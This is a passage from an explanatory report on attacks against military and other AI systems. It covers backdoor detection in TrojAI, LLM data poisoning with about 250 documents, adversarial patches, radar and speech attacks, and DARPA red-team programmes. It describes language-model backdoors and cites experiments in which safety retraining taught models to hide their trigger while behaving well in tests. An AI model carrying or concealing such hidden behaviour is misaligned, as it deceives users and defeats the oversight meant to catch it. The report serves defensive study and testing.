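| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 | – |
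| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of a text's tone | 0.95 | – |
| January 2022 | Language models for three tasks | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors, more varied | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| August 2023 | Navigation agents | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
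| February 2024 | Detectors of hackers' control traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

Both families did worst on the network traffic detectors of February 2024. These detectors resemble those a military cyberdefence team might use, and an intruder could evade a backdoored one by including the trigger in the traffic.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If a model has a backdoor, some small change to the input should produce the same wrong answer on many different inputs. Trigger reconstruction searches for that change. For images, a typical search looks for a patch t that solves:

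minimise the average of L(f(x + t), l) over many clean images x, plus λ × size of t

Here f is the model, l is the suspected wrong label, L measures how far the model's output is from that label, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patches. This resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that one patch has to work on many images. The program repeats the search for each label and compares the patch sizes. If most labels need a patch covering a fifth of the picture but "civilian car" needs only a hundredth, the model may have a backdoor that makes it label other vehicles as civilian cars.

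In the first object-detection round, the organisers allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners averaged 50 hours because they had to consider every object, label and box. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by trying many boxes briefly and continuing only with the promising ones.

A fast search does not help if it is designed for the wrong kind of trigger. A method that assumes a small patch may miss a colour filter over the whole picture. One of the teams also showed that an attacker can train the model to make the trigger hard to find with the usual search.

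Text is also difficult to search because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. One solution is to let the search blend many words mathematically and then gradually force it to choose one. For large language models, the Purdue team searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. Its program tried each possible first word and checked whether the model then gave unusually high probabilities to all the words that followed.

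This worked perfectly in April 2024, but the task was easier than it sounds. The hidden test set contained only 12 models, and their backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words. The organisers then made the backdoors subtler. In a later round, a triggered model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised an invented product in varying words.

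Less reliable backdoors can also be harder to find. All the triggers in the April 2024 test worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The organisers also took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 other models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might accept a less reliable trigger to avoid detection, since a painted mark that hides a tank 60 per cent of the time is still very useful. But reliability had a much smaller effect on detection in an earlier round of question-answering models, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

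### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. A program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the largest weight and measures of how the weights vary together. A second classifier learns how these statistics differ between models known to be clean and models known to be backdoored, then uses those differences to assess the suspect model. In the December 2022 round, where the models were PDF malware detectors, one such program assessed all of them in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99.

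Finding a backdoor in a modified model is easier with the original version for comparison. Subtracting the original weights leaves only the changes, which may include the backdoor. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because their internal units are in different orders. Sorting the weights by size partly solves this. On a set of models that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

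The method works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. It also needs examples similar to the suspect model. In the varied object-detection round of February 2023, one team's weight classifiers scored between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing, although they had scored up to 0.96 on the previous round's object detectors. Even when weight analysis succeeds, it produces only a probability that the model has a backdoor, while trigger reconstruction may produce the trigger itself, which an analyst can test.

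### False alarms and clean models with flaws

Some clean models behave as though they had a backdoor. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass might then change its answer about another animal. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and report that they caused persistent false alarms. An opponent who discovers one can exploit it as they would a planted trigger, so a buyer has reason to fix the model even though the flaw does not prove sabotage.

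Half of the models in the contest had backdoors. The share in a public collection is probably tiny, so most of even an accurate detector's alarms there would be false. An agency checking a single model before deployment can investigate an alarm thoroughly, but someone screening the whole collection probably cannot do this for every alarm.

### Removing a backdoor

Replacing a large model is expensive, so TrojAI's later rounds tested ways to repair one that contains a backdoor. One approach rejects inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Another tries to spoil the trigger before the input reaches the model, for instance by blurring an image. Others change the model itself, by retraining it on clean examples or deleting suspicious internal connections.

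The organisers scored repairs by a measure they called fidelity:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100 to 10 per cent and lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

On image classifiers, deleting connections scored 0.52. The best method, which compared the model's internal activity on a suspect picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and then corrected it, scored 0.94 or 0.97 (both figures appear in the final report). Language models were harder to repair. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 scored by the organisers' example program.

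Retraining can even make a backdoor harder to detect. Reese and colleagues cite experiments with language models in which training meant to remove hidden bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well in more of the tests but still had the backdoor. Repairing a model that never had a backdoor usually makes it somewhat less accurate for no benefit.

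### The case for several layers

Because each method misses something, Reese and colleagues recommend checks at every stage. An organisation should know where its data and models came from, have a red team test each model before use, filter suspicious inputs and keep watching how the model behaves. It could screen many models with a fast weight analysis, then run the slower search for a trigger on those flagged.

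The layers of defence need to fail in different ways. If the red team and the input filter both look only for small patches, a backdoor triggered by a colour filter will get past both. Sensor fusion can add a more independent layer, but not if the same supplier planted backdoors in the models for all the sensors.

TrojAI also did not test agents built on language models, and its largest models had about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones. Despite the perfect scores of April 2024, the final report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge, because triggers can be abstract topics or the context of a conversation as well as fixed phrases.

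### How few documents can plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of a model's training text, which could make larger models safer from poisoning because they train on more text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

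About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. The largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of it, but this did not protect the model. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a particular task.

For an attacker who can publish web pages, 250 documents is not many. The Pravda network got far more articles than that into a public web archive, though nobody has reported a hidden trigger in them. Poisoned documents would still have to get past the developer's filters.

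The behaviour in the main experiment was also very simple, with the model producing gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared. This could disable a tool at a bad moment, but the user would notice immediately. An attacker who wanted an intelligence summary to leave out a particular army unit would have to teach the model something much more specific. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough for that, or that the number stays constant for models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

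### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO had much less success planting a backdoor in a military object detector. They collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training pictures and labelled the objects in them as trucks. They then trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector, and tested whether the patch made the detectors mistake other vehicles for trucks.

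With 20 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the attack on the newer version of YOLO never succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent poisoned, the highest success rates were 29 per cent for the older version and 39 per cent for the newer one. The highest rate overall, 52 per cent, required poisoning 40 per cent of the pictures. At that level, the older version's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 94 to about 72 on clean pictures, a drop any competent tester would have noticed.

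Even the successes may not have been due to the patch. The detectors often labelled other vehicles as trucks at a similar or higher rate in pictures without it. With so many false labels, they had probably learned to classify many kinds of vehicle as trucks. The attack had therefore changed the detectors' ordinary behaviour, which a useful backdoor has to leave intact.

TrojAI's organisers could plant much more reliable backdoors because they controlled the whole training process and could leave out models that did not meet their standards. A malicious supplier would have the same freedom. Liezenga and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who can alter the training pictures but not the rest of the training process. Their results suggest that this attacker would struggle with a small set of vehicle pictures, at least with the method they tested. Stealthier methods exist for image classifiers,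 and someone may adapt them to object detectors.

The TNO team also built a defence, AutoDetect, which checks the pictures before anyone trains a model on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it tends to rebuild an artificial patch badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in each small square and flags the picture if the largest error is far outside the normal range.

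On the military pictures it achieved an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.902 for the best existing method the team tried. It was best at finding patches with strong contrast, such as a chessboard, and worse with a picture of a banana on a white background. When set to examine squares of 25 by 25 pixels, it could barely detect patches of 15 by 15 or smaller. The smallest patch, 10 by 10 pixels, had produced the 39 per cent success rate against the newer YOLO, so choosing a small patch would not necessarily make an attack much less effective.

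AutoDetect needs some pictures known to be clean, though 99 were enough for the military set. The researchers added all their patches digitally, mostly to photographs taken from the ground, so it is unclear how the attack or the defence would work with a painted mark seen from a drone. AutoDetect also cannot help a buyer who receives only the finished model, which is the situation TrojAI addressed.

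### Has anyone found one in a military system?

No fielded military model is publicly known to contain a backdoor. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests using TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Attackers had, however, uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code, which is a simpler way to break into the computer of anyone who downloads the model and does not depend on a trigger surviving later training.

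The lack of discoveries is some evidence that crude backdoors are uncommon in public repositories, where outsiders can look for them. It is much weaker evidence about subtle ones, which the same tools might miss, and almost no evidence about military models, which outsiders cannot examine. Chinese military researchers have shown interest in the tactic, listing backdoors among the ways to attack an enemy's AI. But a state that had planted one would have good reason to save it for a war, and a military that discovered one would probably classify the finding.

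A triggered backdoor could also pass for an ordinary mistake. If a detector normally misses 10 tanks in 100 and a painted mark hides five more, its operators may blame the weather. To find the cause, they would need to recover pictures of the missed tanks, look for a common mark, and run the detector again with the mark edited out. If the detector then found the tanks, the mark had caused the misses. The operators would still need the training records to tell whether someone had planted the weakness or the enemy had found an existing flaw.

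## Field tests of attacks on image, radar and speech models

Hiding from a model can take far less preparation than planting a backdoor in one. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, retells a story from Phil Root of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Engineers were training a system to detect people, and a group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to help improve it. On the seventh day, the engineers put a robot carrying the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected.

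All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and one stripped a fir tree and used it as a disguise to approach.

The model had learned what walking people look like, so the Marines created a distribution shift by moving in other ways. They didn't need to know how the model worked internally. A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box at once. But this is an anecdote about an early prototype, with no published error rates. Few soldiers would want to somersault across 300 metres of open ground under fire, and the engineers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data the next day.

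### Attacks on a small image classifier

Researchers usually test more elaborate attacks than these. The 2022 RAND study by Zhang and colleagues tried several, starting with a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars and ships. The classifier identified 73 per cent of the pictures correctly. The researchers then altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the model's error:

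x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, L is the model's error, ∇ₓL is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels, and ε is the size of the change. An attacker without access to the model has to train a substitute and use it to calculate the changes. The researchers tested this with different amounts of knowledge about the model.

| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy after the attack |
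|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten categories would score 10 per cent. Complete secrecy therefore saved the defender only ten percentage points, and the model was still nearly useless.

The black-box attack may have been easier in this test than it would be in the field. CIFAR-10 images are so alike that a substitute model trained on a different set of them learns much the same things as the original. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to make them less similar to the original model's, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent. An army trying to imitate an enemy's satellite-image detector would probably have training images that differ from the enemy's far more than these did.

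One defence, splitting the data among three spare models, left each model with 10 to 12 per cent accuracy under the black-box attack, worse than the single model. The other, scrambling the pixels of every picture before classifying it, made the attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

### Printed patches on a Jeep

Adversarial patches are a more practical method on the battlefield. These are printed or painted patterns that a program designs to disrupt a detector. The RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed patches to the Jeep, including sheets four feet square, and laid others on the ground along its route.

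The patches targeted detectors trained on overhead pictures from satellites, aircraft and a low-flying drone. The team gave the attacker full knowledge of these detectors, and the patches worked well when added to pictures digitally. The team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), measured this by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector locates objects and names them correctly. The larger patches cut the score from 45 to 0 for the detector trained on aircraft pictures, and from 71 to 2 for the one trained on drone pictures. Random patterns of the same size cut the first score only to 27 and did not affect the second, so the design of the patches caused most of the drop.

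The printed patches did far worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, at about 100 feet (30 metres) they made detectors treat the Jeep as two objects instead of one, and higher up they had no effect. Hartnett and colleagues, describing the same experiment, found no video frame in which the patches worked as intended, by drawing false detections onto themselves and suppressing real ones nearby. The two accounts are compatible, because an operator who sees two boxes on a Jeep still knows that something is there.

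Printing did not seem to be the fault, because the patches produced many false detections in close-up phone photographs, while a blank wall produced none. The team suspected that size was the problem. When they digitally shrank a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size, without changing the rest of the picture, it stopped working.

The printed patches had changed size by much more than that. Each pixel in the satellite training pictures covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a pattern 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres wide on the ground. The team printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that width. If each pixel of the drone's video covered 6 centimetres, the sheet would be only 20 pixels wide in the video, and most of the pattern's detail would disappear. The larger pattern, at 320 pixels, would have had to be 96 metres wide to match the satellite pictures, about the length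 of the football field that Zhang and colleagues thought an opponent might have to paint.

This makes the experiment a hard test of the patches, perhaps too hard. The team trained only one patch to tolerate changes in size, and only between half and double. A better-prepared opponent would design the patch for the size at which the enemy's camera would see it, but this requires knowing roughly how high the camera will fly. The detectors were also weak. Each took one to eight hours to train, and the one trained on satellite pictures often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

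Zhang and colleagues at RAND did not study decoys, because they lacked time and resources and the study's sponsor preferred to look at concealment. Their main finding, that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, therefore applies only to attacks meant to hide something. The drone footage suggests that printed patches would also make poor decoys, since those on the Jeep's roof caused no false detections. But it gives no reason to doubt that an inflatable tank would work as a decoy, since it keeps the shape of a tank at any height.

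### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an almost perfect patch would fail against video. Suppose it fools the detector in 99 per cent of frames. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, and at 30 frames a second the average wait is:

1 / (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds

They believe a clever program could use these glimpses to track the vehicle accurately. In a note, they say the figure assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, so each frame gives the detector a fresh chance. On that assumption, the vehicle has about a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten seconds (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

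In real video, two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. The Jeep footage supports this, because the patches' effect depended on the drone's height, which changes slowly.

For example, suppose that the detector's success or failure lasts for two seconds at a time. It still finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, but those frames now come in bursts of 60. The average wait for the first burst is about 200 seconds, and by then the vehicle may have reached a wood or a garage.

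Even if errors were independent, the operator would benefit less than the 3.3-second figure suggests. Detectors also produce false alarms, so a tracking program might ignore anything that appears in only one frame. If it required two detections in a row, it would wait more than five and a half minutes on average. If detections came in two-second bursts, it would wait about 200 seconds and then have 60 consecutive frames to confirm what it had found.

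RAND's broader point still holds for weaker patches. If a patch fools the detector 70 per cent of the time, the average wait for a detection is about five seconds, even with two-second bursts. No patch in a published field test from the air has come close to fooling a detector 99 per cent of the time. The argument also depends on having video, because a satellite that takes one picture gives the detector nothing more to work with until another pass.

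### Radar reflectors

A patch on a roof does not affect synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes collected as the sensor moves. Few people can read these grainy images without special training, so militaries have a strong reason to automate reading them.

An attacker has to change the radar echoes to spoil such an image. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, sends a radar pulse straight back to its source and appears as a bright spot. A reflector only a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. Reflectors are cheap and easy to carry.

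Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar scenes into which another researcher had pasted images of ten types of military vehicle. They then calculated how a one-foot reflector would appear on radar and added it to the scenes. They simulated the whole test and did not place any reflectors in the field.

| Condition | Detector's mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
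| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| Reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

The retrained detector had learned to recognise vehicles despite the bright spot. This is the most favourable case for the defender in the adaptation cycle, because the researchers knew exactly how the attack worked and could generate as many examples as they wanted. An army that had lost track of several vehicles would first have to work out why. The reflectors were also always at the centre of the vehicle, and the researchers did not test the retrained model on other positions or on reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle completely.

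Another drawback of using reflectors to hide is that they attract attention. An analyst who sees a bright spot in an empty field may send a drone to photograph it. That attention would help a decoy. The random reflectors did not lower the detector's score, which suggests that it seldom mistook a bare reflector for a vehicle. A reflector inside a dummy truck might be more convincing.

A transmitter could do more than a reflector by sending false echoes that add or hide objects anywhere in the image, but it would need to track the radar very precisely. The false echoes would deceive a human analyst as easily as a model, so Zhang and colleagues consider this a weakness of the radar rather than the AI.

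### Disguised voices

Intelligence agencies can use models to recognise speakers and transcribe speech in intercepted calls. A speaker can try to defeat these models, but the listener must still be able to understand the message.

The most sophisticated attack the RAND team tried is named after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner. It adds noise that is too faint for a listener to notice but is calculated to make a particular transcription model output the wrong words. In one test the researchers recorded someone saying "we plan on retreating", and the model transcribed the altered recording as "continue forward".

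They then measured how well this attack and three crude tricks stopped a different model from recognising speakers of Mandarin. They chose Mandarin because such models tend to perform worse on it than on English.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Volume turned down | 75% |
| Carlini–Wagner noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static added | 56% |
| Sampling rate reduced | 32% |

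The sampling rate is the number of times a second that a recorder measures sound. Reducing it by 10 per cent greatly impaired the model, though a listener would not notice the difference. This was the easiest attack to carry out and the most effective.

The comparison is not quite fair because the Carlini–Wagner attack was designed to change a transcript, not to disguise a voice. The team confirmed that it could succeed every time at its intended task. But it requires full knowledge of the model and about a minute of computing for each second of speech, and it rarely works over a radio link. When the team sent recordings over a small radio, static spoiled the transcripts of both altered and unaltered clips.

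That last result shows how a speech model can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Bad reception adds static, and cheap equipment may record at an unusual rate. An agency whose speaker-recognition model fails in one region may be unable to tell whether people there have learned to fool it or have poor radios.

The defences are simple too. The operator can train the model on recordings with many sampling rates, or convert every recording to the lowest rate before analysing it. Statistical analysis also separated the crude manipulations from normal recordings quite clearly, though the Carlini–Wagner noise was much harder to detect. A speaker who uses static may therefore avoid identification but still alert the operator to the manipulation.

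Zhang and colleagues were more worried about speech models than about image or radar models. They cited FAKEBOB, a newer black-box attack that had fooled speaker recognition in 70 to 100 per cent of tests that played the audio through a loudspeaker. Such tests typically take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on an intercepted call from a moving car.

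### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion is the main defence that RAND recommends. How much it helps depends on how the operator combines the results.

Suppose that a camera, a radar and a radio receiver watch the same place. Each misses 20 per cent of real targets, independently of the others, and wrongly reports a target in 1 per cent of empty places. The operator could require a majority of the three to agree, or could accept a report from any one of them. If a patch then blinds the camera completely, the rates become:

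| Rule | Misses normally | Misses with the camera blinded | False alarms normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 36% | 0.03% |
| Any one is enough | 0.8% | 4% | 3% |

Accepting any single report protects best against concealment, but it produces about 100 times as many false alarms and makes decoys easier to use, because one convincing signature is enough. Majority voting is harder to fool with decoys but more vulnerable to concealment.

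The table is also valid only if sensors fail independently, but they often fail together. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of these three kinds of sensor failed to detect the pedestrian correctly as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

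The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody was trying to fool the car, but an opponent who could make a military system repeatedly reclassify an object might cause the same failure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fusion system should keep a record of each object and update it with every report, even if the sensors disagree about what the object is. They also suggest examining each picture at several magnifications, since a patch that works at one size probably fails at others. Both suggestions are sensible, but the researchers based the first on an accident report and did not test a combined system against an opponent. A barn roof hides a tank from cameras and does much to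 hide it from other sensors, so an opponent would not need a separate trick against each.

### Newer patches seen from the air

Attacks had worked much better in an earlier field test than in RAND's. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patches on the roofs of real cars and on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are well above RAND's limit of about 30 metres, yet the patches reduced the detector's confidence scores for the cars by 25 to 85 per cent.

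Preparation probably explains much of the difference. Like the RAND team, Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector, but they also photographed the same street and car park beforehand and designed each patch at roughly the size it would have in those photographs. An army could do this to protect a missile launcher that stays in one place, but it would be much harder for a convoy that the enemy might photograph anywhere, from any height.

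The detector misses a car only if the attack pushes its confidence score below a threshold, usually 0.5. One car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288. A white car in the car park kept three-quarters of its score on average, so the detector would still have reported it if its score had started at 0.9, while a blue car in the same car park lost four-fifths of its score. The cars differed in colour and lighting, which hardly change from one frame to the next, so these results are also evidence against RAND's assumption of independent errors.

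Three papers from 2026 also cover this subject. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran new digital experiments in which patterned strips on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5 per cent, more than a roof patch did. The roof patch did better in their physical results, but those figures are identical to the ones in Du and colleagues' earlier paper, which their table cites, so they should not count as a second field test.

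Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied how patches perform when limited to what a person could print and stick on a roof. They measured the colours their printer could reproduce, which were 46 per cent less vivid than designers usually assume, and limited the pattern to detail that a camera could see from above. They then tested the patches in a computer-generated city.

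The attack succeeded far less often when the camera was higher. Against a model that labels every pixel of a picture, which the researchers had used to design the patch, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent at 40 to 50 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also depended on the viewing angle, falling from 29 per cent when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when it looked from more than 60 degrees to the side.

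The researchers also compared the patch with an ordinary printed design of the same size. Against object detectors, the adversarial patch's success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary design's. Between half and nine-tenths of the patch's apparent success came from having any object on the roof. Studies without this comparison may credit the pattern with an effect that a plain sheet could produce.

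An experiment by Shrestha and colleagues shows that practical patches are much weaker than laboratory ones because they must work on whatever picture the enemy happens to take. When the researchers designed a separate printable patch for each of 24 pictures, every patch succeeded. A single printable patch designed to work on all vehicles succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures.

Finally, they stuck printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying at about 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as:

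1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the physical test could not show whether the simulation was wrong. The researchers also warn against treating photographs of scale models as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

The most impressive claims concern clothing. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns in military colours that are meant to hide people from drones without looking odd to human observers. In digital tests, the patterns hid a person from the detector used to design them 93 per cent of the time, and from seven other detectors 40 to 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then printed a shirt and trousers, used a drone to film one person wearing them, and reported that the clothes still worked.

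The paper does not give the drone's height or its distance from the person. The researchers had designed the patterns for cameras only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. That is closer to the view from a low hill than from an aircraft overhead, where a crouching soldier would look very different.

| Test | What the camera saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | A real Jeep, from up to 120 metres | No frame in which the patches worked as intended |
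| Du and colleagues | Real cars, from 40 and 60 metres | Confidence fell by 25–85% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, simulation | Vehicles in a virtual city, from 19 to 63 metres | Success fell from 69% to 4% with height |
| Shrestha and colleagues, photographs | Model vehicles, equivalent to 21–49 metres | 0 of 21 attempts succeeded |
| Yan and colleagues | One person in printed clothes, height not given | Clothes reported effective |

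RAND's view that printed patches are a poor way to hide from a high-flying aircraft or satellite still stands, and the newer simulation supports it, since the attack had almost stopped working at 63 metres. But the figure of 100 feet applies to RAND's own patches, camera and detectors, and the car tests show that a carefully prepared patch can do better. Patches remain a threat at low altitude, where small drones fly. Even there, a patch is only worth using if it works better than a tarpaulin, and none of these studies compared the two.

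### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks of this kind. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), started work in 2020 and looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack rather than just one. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of its teams. Other participants, including IBM, the research organisation MITRE, Two Six Technologies, the University of Chicago and Google, produced tools that anyone could use to test a model.

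These tools included Armory, a software test bed, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. GARD also supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Hartnett and colleagues used to create the patches for their Jeep. These tools made it easier to compare defences, but no defence from the programme guarantees that a model will resist deception.

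The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team that can attack complete military systems in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the reason for the programme is that researchers have not demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The programme focuses on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

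SABER's red team may combine physical tricks, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. For example, it might jam a drone's radio link to make the drone rely on its own vision, then show it a misleading object. The programme manager's plan, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), lists eight points of attack, from the scenery that appears in training pictures to the finished model. The programme covers only attacks that affect the AI, so jamming that merely cuts a drone off from its operator is outside its scope.

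The plan covers 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses difficult terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, so the red team can learn from one attempt before the next.

Bastian proposes to measure the red team's effectiveness, R, with a formula:

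R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. The target is a 20 per cent increase in R by the third experiment and a 40 per cent increase by the fourth.

Suppose all three weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, with T and C also at 0.5. R is then 2. If the team later achieves the same slowdown in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 3, a gain of 50 per cent. The team would beat its final target without slowing the vehicle any further. This makes some sense, since an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack, but a rise in R does not necessarily mean that any single attack puts the vehicle in greater danger.

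The plan's measure for the drone needs correcting. It divides the drone's mission failure rate, P, by its normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would increase P and lower the red team's score. Using the success rate under attack as P would avoid this.

Companies were to supply the core of the red team, working with national laboratories, other government research centres and military operators. Separate "blue teams" would provide the vehicles and drones. Bastian presented the plan in March 2025 at a meeting for prospective bidders, before DARPA had chosen contractors or run any experiments. The plan divided the work between groups with different levels of secrecy, including a classified one, so the public may never learn about the most serious weaknesses the red team finds.

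### What US rules require

The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not set a maximum error rate or prescribe which tricks testers must try, so a weapon could pass tests with inflatable tanks without being tested against a Marine hiding in a box.

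In December 2024 the department's operational test office issued a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Three months later, Bastian argued that the military still had no proper way to test them against deliberate attack. Ordinary cybersecurity testing has six phases, ending with an assessment in which a red team plays the enemy. The equivalent process for AI security stopped after three early steps, two of them still only conceptual. There were also no proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team and no test range for combining physical, digital and cyber attacks.

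In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half of the operational test office's staff.

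## AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia test military AI against each other in combat. Russian jamming cut the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, so Ukrainian developers added software that could finish the flight without a pilot. Russia built similar drones. By May 2026, Russian trucks were appearing with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones.

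### Why jamming led to onboard guidance

Both armies rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. A jammer drowns out the video and the pilot's commands with radio noise. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American research institute CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, and larger jammers with their own generators to cover much wider areas.

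Pilots can lose the link to their drones even without Russian jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal when a drone flies low, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds. In that time a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 to 42 metres, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

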